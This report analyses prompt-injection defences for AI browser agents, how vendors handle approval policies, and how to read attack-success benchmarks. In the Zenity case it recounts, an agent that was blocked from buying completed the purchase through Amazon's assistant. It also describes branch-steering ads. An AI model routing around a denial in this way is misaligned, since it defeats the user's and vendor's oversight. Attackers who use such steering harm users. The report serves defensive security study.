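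*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with plans. Its agent writes a small program for each step, rather than one for the whole task, based only on the trusted parts of the screen. The program fixes in advance what to ask about the hidden parts and how to use the answers. In the paper's example, a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The program sets the review as the text to type and "Description" as the field to type it in. If the review contains an instruction to use the title field instead, the agent copies that instruction along with the rest of the text. A model that can't see the hidden parts then locates the field on the screen, so a misleading advertisement can't divert the click.

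Choudhary and colleagues, of Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, prove that untrusted content can influence actions only in the ways these programs permit. The proof assumes that the masks cover everything an attacker controls.

All three masking designs need labels, which few if any websites supply today. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and two colleagues at Berkeley, 2026) describes an attempt to do without them. For each button or link, a model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model is given only the task and the chain of page elements leading to that button or link, so reviews elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. A second procedure works down through the page, looking for signs such as a "Customer Reviews" heading, and labels everything below such a heading before any model has read it.

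Across more than 1,500 popular websites, the two methods left about 0.1% of the chains open to an attacker's text. In attacks on test websites, Prismata reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. It handles only text so far, and its labels come from a model, so its guarantee is weaker than that of SPIDES. However, a user could use it today on websites that have done nothing to support it.

### What the protection costs

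The table shows how many ordinary tasks agents completed with and without each design when nobody was attacking.

| Design | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task plans (Foerster and colleagues) | 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved unprotected | 109 | 31 at the first attempt, 62 within five | 1.9 times the tokens |
| The same design, run by Choudhary and colleagues | 400 WebArena tasks | 55.1% | 13.2% | Nearly 3 times the running time |
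| Secure-CUA | The same 400 tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% | About 3 times the running time |
| SPIDES | 56 tasks on simulated websites, five models | 58–91% | 67–86% | 1.8 approvals per completed task, about twice the token cost |
| Masking with restricted answers, run by Zverev and colleagues | The same 56 tasks | 58–91% | 43–68% | Many more questions to the second model |
| Prismata | WebArena tasks | 29.9% | 26.6% | Extra model calls to label pages |

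Planning everything in advance clearly reduces performance the most. Foerster and colleagues say their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts and assumes somebody can pick out the successful one. The design kept 28% with one attempt, which is usually all a person gets when sending an agent to rebook an appointment. The paper's reported gain for a small open model likewise compares three attempts with one.

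Secure-CUA and SPIDES come much closer to unprotected agents in the share of tasks completed, probably because they can adjust to each new page. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES reduced that share from about 91% to 86%. With Claude Opus 5.5, it raised it from about 58% to 67%. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked the unprotected agent when a task included passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those from the main model.

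In Nikolić and colleagues' own tests, agents using masking with restricted answers completed about as many tasks as they did without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the price. The method did much worse on the SPIDES tasks, many of which require free text that restricted answers can't express. Each team chose tasks that its design could be expected to handle, so I trust comparisons within a test more than those between tests.

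### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a step to a plan may still be able to choose which of the existing steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Nearly every plan for a web task includes closing a cookie banner if there is one, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The model that reads the screen reports a banner, the program takes the branch for closing it, and the click opens the attacker's website. The attacker doesn't have to give the agent an instruction, because the click was already in the plan. If a later step enters the user's email address, the agent could enter it on the attacker's site.

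The researchers tried two checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught simple image advertisements, which the code marks as advertising, but not advertisements built as small web pages. The other check, a second model, couldn't screen out false banners without also blocking legitimate tasks. It missed an advertisement with subtly altered pixels that misled the first model about where to click. The plan still limits the damage, since a program with no payment step can't make a payment.

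*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem more widely in October. Its attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a plain two-model design, so the plan alone hardly helped. Both agents used a small open model to read the screen, so the rates for ChatGPT or Claude could be much lower.

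Their solution, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything. These limits specify which websites the branch may contact and, where an approved map of the site exists, which operations and values it may use. A program between the browser and the network checks every request against them. The agent might still click the false cookie banner, but the program would block the resulting request to the attacker's website.

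COBRA stopped every attack in the team's own benchmark. On four existing benchmarks, it stopped all 1,259 attacks within its scope, while another 53 fell outside it. It can't block harm that involves no web request or tool call, such as deleting a local file through the desktop. It kept 97% of the plain two-model design's completed tasks, but that design has a low completion rate.

The other designs resist steering to different degrees. In six attacks that planted false data instead of instructions, masking with restricted answers failed 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. SPIDES blocked all six because it requires approval for important actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The user then has to make the decision, and the result assumes that they never approve a harmful request.

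Secure-CUA lets a website's data influence the agent in any way its programs permit. If a program opens the message that looks most urgent, an attacker can write a message that looks urgent. Choudhary and colleagues also found a related weakness in whole-task plans. They misled the model that locates buttons, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted one post instead of upvoting another. The program had taken the correct branch but received the wrong coordinates.

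None of these designs can prevent certain kinds of steering. If a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the reviews have to influence the purchase, and a label can show that a stranger wrote a review but not whether it is honest. Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews from Prismata's scope for this reason.

### Products and prototypes

Of these designs, only Google's was written for a widely used product, and the first version in Chrome left out part of it. Firefox AI Mode also has a structural protection, mainly because its agent can do so little. The rest are prototypes. SOPGuard runs in a modified copy of BrowserOS, and the other papers report tests on benchmark websites. The large companies do have links to this research: Microsoft staff worked on SPIDES, Google staff worked on Secure-CUA, and two of the masking paper's authors are at Anthropic.

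Getting websites labelled may be harder than building the software. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules to mark all the untrusted parts of each of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. OpenAI had already asked website owners to add accessibility tags to help Atlas. When the researchers had a model write the rules instead, it missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but it missed about 6% on Booking.com and 8% on GitLab, and an attacker needs only one missed place. Website owners have little reason to add labels until browsers use them, and browser makers can't rely on labels while hardly any websites have them.

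## When must the agent stop and ask?

Most current browser agents are supposed to ask the user before sending a message, spending money or deleting something. The companies agree less about what an agent may do once it has approval. For example, ChatGPT can make a payment that the user has confirmed, but Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make payments at all. Asking gives users only limited protection, because they approve requests by habit, see too little of what the agent is about to do, or have to decide at the wrong moment. An agent that is not allowed to press a button can also sometimes get another program to do the job, as happened when Zenity tested Atlas on Amazon.

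### Controls in the current products

The companies use three main controls. Site permissions determine which websites the agent may open or act on. Confirmations make it pause before particular actions. A few actions are off limits to the agent even with the user's approval, so the user has to do them.

The table compares these controls in five products. The ChatGPT row is based on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The next three rows are based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Microsoft's help page for Copilot in Edge. Google's page is from July 2026 and the others are from the autumn. In the Comet row, the site controls come from Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* and the rest comes from The Hans India's *Perplexity’s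 Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*.

| Product | Permission per site | Needs confirmation | Barred even with approval | Passwords and payment details | Sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own browsers | Asks for each new site by default | Payments, bookings, messages, deletions, sharing personal data | None listed | User enters passwords in a secure form or on the website, never in the chat | No extra rule listed |
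| Claude in Chrome | Depends on the mode; users can always allow a site | Entering sensitive data, granting authorisations, permanent deletions, changing permission settings | Purchases, trades, creating accounts, changing system files | No card or ID data; 1Password can fill in logins | Asks before opening financial sites |
| Gemini in Chrome | Gemini chooses the sites | Starting a task, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling | Completing payments, accepting terms, creating accounts (the user takes over) | Google Password Manager fills in logins, with permission | Asks before sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
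| Copilot in Edge | Asks if a site seems unrelated to the task | Buying, booking, sending email, deleting calendar events | None listed | No access to saved passwords, autofill or wallet | User may have to watch or take over, for example at a bank |
| Comet | Business administrators choose full control, read-only or no access | Logins and purchases | None listed | Asks before logging in | No extra rule listed |

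When moving the dental check-up, ChatGPT would ask before confirming the new booking, Gemini would ask before submitting the form, and Copilot would ask for the user's attention. Claude in Chrome might press Confirm without asking. In the side panel that most subscribers now have, its default mode is "Automatically approve", in which an automatic check replaces most requests to the user. The actions that always need approval don't include making bookings or sending messages, although OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all list sending messages. If the clinic wanted a deposit, Claude would be the strictest because it is not allowed to pay. ChatGPT could pay after the user confirmed, while Gemini and Copilot would leave the payment details or the last step to the user.

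Comet is the hardest agent to classify because accounts of it conflict. Perplexity says Comet pauses before logins and purchases, and that the user can then allow the action once or always. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of deployed agents' safety features published in February 2026, found that Comet, unlike ChatGPT agent, proceeds on its own once started. The index's entry on Comet adds that the testers never saw a request for approval, although they could stop the agent at any time. Perhaps their tasks never reached a login or a purchase.

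The written rules are also looser than a table suggests. Google writes that Gemini "aims to" ask and "may" hand a payment over to the user. Anthropic's own pages are somewhat inconsistent. One guide says that Claude never pauses to ask in the mode called "Skip all approvals", but it also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode. The same guide requires approval for entering sensitive data, while Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists this as prohibited. Google and Anthropic both hold the user responsible for what the agent does, and Google includes unexpected purchases.

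Agents that operate a whole desktop can have fewer checks. Anthropic warns that when Claude uses the screen directly, it works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". The News International reports that users of Gemini's Mac app can pause the agent and approve its actions in advance.

### How the limits have moved

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) described two protections that ended with the browser in August 2026. Atlas paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. It also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent could not act through the user's accounts.

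The closest replacements for the logged-out mode are ChatGPT's cloud browser and built-in browser, which keep their logins separate from the user's Chrome. The Chrome extension does not. However, a login in the cloud browser remains available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent gains access to more accounts as people use it.

OpenAI's rule that the user must watch the agent is hardly practical when the agent works after the user has closed the computer. The cloud browser instead relies on site permissions and confirmations in the chat. Permission to use a site doesn't count as approval for a consequential action there.

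Other limits have loosened quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that sign-in was added in August, and by late November OpenAI listed payments among the actions that ChatGPT would ask the user to confirm first. In August, Anthropic barred Claude in Chrome from permanently deleting emails or files, but by November the user could approve such deletions. Anthropic also used to block banking sites, but Claude now asks for permission to open them.

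Google has moved the other way in one respect, by adding a plan review. Its April help page had no such step, but by July users had to check Gemini's plan and press "Start Task". Users have had to press the buy button themselves since at least January, when 9to5Google (2026) reported this requirement.

### Two policies in detail

OpenAI's confirmation policy is the most specific about timing. Before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it has to explain what it will share, where the information will go and why. It then asks immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the whole task. For example, if a user approved a hotel's website at the start of a booking, ChatGPT would have to ask again when it reached a required field for a passport number.

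The policy also states that nothing on a website can authorise ChatGPT to share information or take a sensitive action. So the planted text in Zenity's WhatsApp attack, which claimed that the user had already agreed, wouldn't count as permission. But OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether the harness enforces this rule or only the model does, and a convincing website could mislead the model.

Claude Duet, Anthropic's always-on assistant, has a shorter list. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet should ask before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It may not trade securities or transfer money between accounts, even if the user approves. Duet never receives passwords directly, and automated systems review its proposed actions and try to stop card and ID numbers from leaking.

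Duet can therefore buy things, which Claude in Chrome cannot, although both are Anthropic products. One reason may be that Duet's digital wallets use a virtual card, so the shop never gets the user's real card details. Customers can also often dispute a card payment, whereas a completed transfer or share trade is hard to reverse.

Users may find Duet's approval requests harder to judge than a browser agent's. Duet starts work unprompted, so a request to send or sign something can reach the user's phone hours after they last thought about the matter. A user watching a browser agent fill in a form knows which task the request belongs to.

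### Why approval can fail

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, published in April 2026, examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through without anyone reviewing them. Some users had switched to "YOLO mode", which allows everything, because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session.

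These figures come from reports of things going wrong, so they don't show how often users catch a harmful action. The paper's examples are typed commands rather than clicks on a web page, but a browser agent that asks before every click would create much the same burden.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may just as well come from fatigue or a deadline. A product that learns from past decisions could mistake a tired user's approvals for a preference and stop asking.

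Even a careful user may not have enough information to judge the agent's request. In 31 of the incident reports, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. On the web, a request to click "Continue" likewise doesn't show what the click will do, and the user may not have seen the hidden text that led the agent to propose it.

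*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a November user study with 80 volunteers that compares four designs for approval requests. They range from the conventional request, which leaves out the details of the action, the policy that applies, the agent's earlier steps and their combined consequence, to one that includes all four. A user who sees only the latest step might approve an action that is harmless alone but completes something the policy forbids.

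An agent can also ask too early or too late. When a user approves Gemini's plan to move the dental check-up, Gemini hasn't yet found that the only free time on Thursday requires a deposit. Asking just before pressing Submit can be too late to protect the user's balance, because a web page's scripts can read a form field as soon as the agent types in it. Anthropic's rule that Claude asks before entering sensitive information is safer on this point. OpenAI's rule is as safe only if ChatGPT treats typing into a page as sending.

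Companies have made the approval request more useful for passwords. When Claude requests a login from 1Password, the user can see which one, choose another or refuse. Anthropic says the approval covers one task and that 1Password's extension locks itself whenever Claude takes control of the browser. Zenity's earlier attack on Comet relied on that extension being unlocked.

### Letting a second model approve

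To reduce approval fatigue, the companies have a second model, or a separate check by the same model, decide routine cases. Anthropic introduced auto mode in its coding agent partly for this reason, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, and now uses it in Claude in Chrome. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action in Chrome, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking about every step.

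OpenAI leaves fewer approval decisions to ChatGPT in its cloud browser. Under the "Auto approve" setting, ChatGPT reviews the address of each new website and asks the user only if the site seems unsafe. The user still has to confirm payments and other consequential actions.

An automatic check doesn't get tired, and it is clearly an improvement for users who would otherwise allow everything. Its most obvious drawback is that it screens only for danger, whereas a person can also notice an ordinary mistake. If Claude booked a check-up for the wrong Thursday, the click on Confirm would look safe, but the user would have noticed the date.

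The check can also be exposed to the attack it is supposed to stop. Anthropic's check can receive the latest screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text. Google's User Alignment Critic avoids this because it never receives the page. Anthropic recommends that users watch the agent closely, or consider switching to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

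Finally, an agent that is refused permission may find another way to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means in that case. Claude should look for another way after a block, and doing so is often helpful. Whether it is safe depends on whether the next check detects that the result is the one just refused.

### The Amazon purchase

Zenity's researchers tested Atlas with a signed-in Amazon account. The agent added a shipping address and put a tablet in the cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it when the researchers tried to have it complete the purchase. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, the AI shopping assistant built into Amazon's site, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. Gulf News reports that Rufus needed no manipulation or planted instructions.

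OpenAI's limit worked as intended, since Atlas never pressed the final button, but it didn't stop Atlas from placing the order another way. Atlas was free to type a message into a chat box, as agents routinely do, and Amazon's assistant had no obvious reason to refuse a request from a signed-in customer's account. Each company had a sensible rule for its own software, but the purchase still went through when Atlas passed the request to Amazon's assistant. An attacker who chose the shipping address could presumably have used the same steps to steal the tablet.

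A rule that requires confirmation for certain outcomes would cover more than one that requires it for clicking certain buttons. OpenAI's current policy requires confirmation before "making purchases", which should include a purchase through Rufus. But ChatGPT then has to detect that a message will lead to an order, which is easy if the message is "please complete my order" and harder if it is a "yes" to something the shop's assistant has just offered. A fuller approval request would also help, by showing that the message would buy the tablet in the cart and send it to a new address.

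Customers would be better protected if their bank or digital wallet asked them to approve each order, or if their card had a low spending limit. These safeguards would apply no matter which program placed the order.

The same gap can appear within one company's products, because agents increasingly connect directly to other services instead of clicking through websites. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* describes a connection that lets Claude send a reply the user has requested but not read. Duet, by contrast, is supposed to ask before sending. *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that Perplexity Computer asks before it sends, deletes or buys something, but that this requirement doesn't restrict workflows started by a connected service.

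OpenAI has tried to close this gap for site tools, which are functions that a website offers directly to ChatGPT. These tools may do things that no button on the page can do, so OpenAI applies the same confirmations to them as to clicks and also reviews each call before it runs. That extra review would not have covered Rufus, because Atlas reached it through an ordinary text box.

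## How often do attacks succeed, and can companies' figures be compared?

In tests from the summer of 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded about 2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. These rates can't be compared directly, because the two companies used different sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested its model with safeguards while Anthropic tested Claude without them. Most comparisons between companies have similar problems. The published figures are more useful for comparing models given the same test, though even then small differences are weak evidence that one model is more resistant than another.

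### One attempt and many

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. An attacker who plants a comment on a web page may get one attempt at each agent that reads it, while one who emails the same person every morning gets many.

The simplest way to get from one attempt to many is to assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

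1 − (1 − p)^k

On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the red-teaming company, Anthropic reported an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate over 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998^15, or 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

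With more attempts, the formula can be badly wrong. The table compares its predictions with reported results for models without added safeguards, though GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from SuperAlign's summary of that model's system card, and the rest from Anthropic's July 2026 card.

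| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-based tasks | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
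| Claude Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 11 of 129 scenarios (9%) |

The formula overstates the risk in every row because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. This is clearest in the desktop test, where Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, but all the successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The formula applies the 0.54% average to every scenario and so predicts that Shade would break about nine of them, when it broke only one.

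The same thing happens whenever success rates vary between scenarios. Applying the formula to the average rate gives a higher answer than applying it to each scenario and averaging the results. So the formula is best used as a ceiling for an attacker who keeps trying attacks of the same quality. An attacker who learns can exceed that ceiling, because p rises from one attempt to the next. For example, Atlas's classifier stopped the first website that Zenity built for its WhatsApp attack, but the researchers eventually found a version that worked.

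In its own test, OpenAI measured an attack success rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Over 15 attempts, that would rise to at most 3.1%, but Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. The extra attempts therefore can't explain the whole gap, and Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for the model to resist.

The rate per attempt matters most for attacks on large numbers of people. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 100,000 agents read a page and an average of 0.2% follow the attacker's instructions, the attacker can expect to hijack about 200, whether or not the agents fail independently. But if many of them run the same model on similar tasks, the actual number could vary widely, since one text might hijack almost none of them and another might hijack thousands. For attacks on a specific person, the rate over many attempts is more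 relevant.

### Small numbers of scenarios

Precise-looking percentages can come from very few scenarios. With 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop tests also had 14 scenarios. If the figures count scenarios, as seems likely, the safeguards protected three more of them, which is a real benefit but too few to justify the decimal places.

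A change in one scenario's result moves such a score by seven percentage points. In the July desktop test, safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The attacker probably happened to succeed once in a scenario where it had narrowly failed before, as the safeguards are unlikely to have made the model worse.

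Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 desktop scenarios. By a standard statistical calculation, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about a third of similar scenarios, so its rate on desktop tasks is still largely unknown. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had already published attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts with Opus 4.5, so SuperAlign seems too generous in describing the Opus 4.6 card as the first in which a major lab had made prompt injection measurable. In the Opus 4.5 test, attacks on rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder. Those models are now a year old, and the figures mainly show how often attacks succeeded when the first browser agents reached consumers.

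### The Gray Swan results

The closest thing to a shared test is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. It builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper with staff of the British and American government bodies that test AI models.

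For the benchmark, participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios. Each attack had to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or make an unintended payment. Anthropic removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. OpenAI's card uses 1,810 attacks from the first quarter of 2026 and from April.

The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

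| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026: 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's card, September 2026: 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |
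| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with a figure in both columns. Its attack success rate was 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other, although both tests allowed the same number of attempts and used attacks from the same contest organiser. Evidently, either the two sets of attacks differ in difficulty or the companies ran the model under different conditions, so a score from one column can't be reliably ranked against scores in the other.

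Sol's results on both companies' attack sets allow an uncertain estimate of Astra's rate on Anthropic's set. Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's on OpenAI's set, and the same ratio on Anthropic's set would give Astra about 6%, close to Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. This may be roughly right, but it assumes that the extra 680 attacks affect both models equally, which nobody has shown, and it ignores the safeguards.

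OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra but didn't say which safeguards it had or give an attack success rate without them. Anthropic ran Claude with no additional safeguards and tested its rivals through their public endpoints, which may have had some. If this difference affected Anthropic's ranking, it probably helped the rivals, so it can't explain Claude's lead in the first column.

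A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than attackers reached against Opus 5 when they had 15 attempts. In July 2026, Opus 5 was therefore almost certainly more resistant than Sol to this particular set of attacks. Astra, which OpenAI released six weeks later, has probably narrowed the gap considerably.

The small differences near the top of the table aren't meaningful. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards against misuse, yet their rates differ by 0.2 points. If the benchmark averages over its 28 scenarios, a single scenario where attacks succeed a little over half the time could account for Opus 5's entire 2.0% rate. Muse Spark's 16.5% would require successful attacks in at least five scenarios.

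The timing of the attacks also affects comparisons. Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because participants in the competition that supplied the attacks had targeted that model, so some of the attacks were in effect tailored to it. Opus 5 had an advantage because it came out in July, months after people wrote the attacks, so nobody could have tailored them to its weaknesses. Astra had the same advantage in September.

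Both companies also have links to the test. Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, and OpenAI staff co-wrote the competition paper. Anthropic says its models never saw its browser test environments during training, but it gives no such assurance when describing the IPI benchmark, and neither does OpenAI. Such an assurance would make the scores more convincing, though its absence isn't evidence that either company trained on the attacks.

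### When the order reverses

For the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's own test and Gray Swan's benchmark give opposite rankings. TechRepublic reports OpenAI's average success rates for instructions planted in tools and external content, which OpenAI added to its card on 3 August 2026:

| Model | OpenAI's test with GPT-Red | Gray Swan, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
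| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most resistant of the three models in OpenAI's figures, but Sol is in Gray Swan's. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, also supplied attacks for training these models. All three may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack about equally well, while Sol, the most capable, may cope better with unfamiliar attacks. If so, Gray Swan's ranking is the better guide to what a new attacker could do. But the two tests also differ in their scenarios and in how they count attempts, so this explanation is only a guess.

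The ranking of Claude models also differs between tests. Mythos 5 had the second-lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, where it did better than Sonnet 5. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

Companies' figures are especially hard to compare for browser agents. Gray Swan's benchmark compares companies, but it covers coding, desktop use and software tools, with no separate category for browsers. Anthropic's browser test covers only Claude. Anyone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude for web use has to infer which is safer from tests of other tasks.

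### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

In its July card, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards. The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model might have solved browser-based prompt injection.

The test was fairly demanding in some respects. Professional red-teamers had ten attempts at each scenario. The agent, running in Claude Cowork's software, always encountered the attack in a screenshot or page text, so a run could not count as safe just because the agent got lost on the way to the malicious page. A program in each environment, rather than another model, determined whether the attack had worked.

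However, the zero is better evidence for auto mode than for Opus 5. Here are the numbers of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, for models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

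Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half the scenarios when it had no safeguards, and in none when it had auto mode. With auto mode on, the test shows little difference between models whose results differ greatly without it.

Sonnet 5's apparent advantage over Opus 5 also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Attempts succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 (3.70%) as against Sonnet 5 (0.93%), but the number of scenarios broken was similar, at 11 and 9. Within those scenarios, attacks worked more than 40% of the time on Opus 5 and roughly 13% of the time on Sonnet 5. An attacker with ten attempts at one target would therefore have had similar chances against either model, while one who planted an attack once and waited for many agents to encounter it would have done better against Opus 5.

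As a rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, or 2.3% for 129 scenarios. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 0.23%. Ten attempts in the same scenario share the same page, task and safeguards, so they provide much less information than attempts in ten different scenarios.

Even the 2.3% holds only for scenarios like the 129 in the test. In daily use, most pages contain no attack, so the chance that a given task ends in a hijacking is far lower. But a determined attacker would look for a scenario unlike those tested, and the calculation sets no limit on how often such attacks would succeed.

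The browser results also don't include how often auto mode blocked harmless actions, and an agent that refused to do anything would also have scored zero. The card also lacks a live test. Anthropic's cards for earlier models included a bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly. In July, the company was still setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5 and promised to add the results later.

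### What the companies disclose

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Its cards give attack success rates by attempt and by scenario, with and without safeguards, and separately for coding, desktop and browser use. The worst figure for any current model in this field comes from Anthropic's own September card, which reports a 90.93% success rate for a stronger version of Shade against Opus 5 in coding. A company that had never run such a test, or never published the result, would appear safer.

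OpenAI now discloses more than it did at the start of the year. VentureBeat compared the developers' disclosures in early 2026 and cited a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI. Attempts to get round the model's rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's own card had no equivalent figures. (These were jailbreaks by users, not planted instructions, but the effect of persistence is similar.)

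By September, OpenAI's Astra card reported Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks with an increasing number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every one. But the card's section on prompt injection doesn't give a separate result for browsing or compare ChatGPT with and without its classifiers and confirmations. Both companies have also dropped tests that had become too easy, which is sensible but makes it hard to follow either company's progress for more than a few releases.

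The comparative figures for Google and Meta come mainly from documents published by their competitor Anthropic. These include the 16.5% figure for Meta's Muse Spark and the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that Anthropic advises against comparing. Google's description of its security design for Chrome gives no attack success rate. VentureBeat's comparison lists the outside organisations that tested Google's model, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo, but the list doesn't show how often their attacks worked.

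Meta employees helped write the competition paper, but it lists no authors from Google, Microsoft or Perplexity. Most public evidence on Microsoft's Copilot in Edge comes from demonstrations like Zenity's, which give no success rates.

Customers could learn little about Perplexity's Comet from a model's score, because Comet can run on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues' study of leaks between websites is more useful here because it tested finished products and the researchers had no agent to sell. Comet and Atlas, with three different models between them, leaked data in 61% to 67% of runs. Those rates are far above Gray Swan's, even though each run was a single attempt. The models were older, and making an agent enter text in a web form may be easier than making it cause the harms Gray Swan's attackers aimed for. The similar results for Comet and Atlas suggest that the choice of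 company mattered less in that test than the lack of any barrier between websites.

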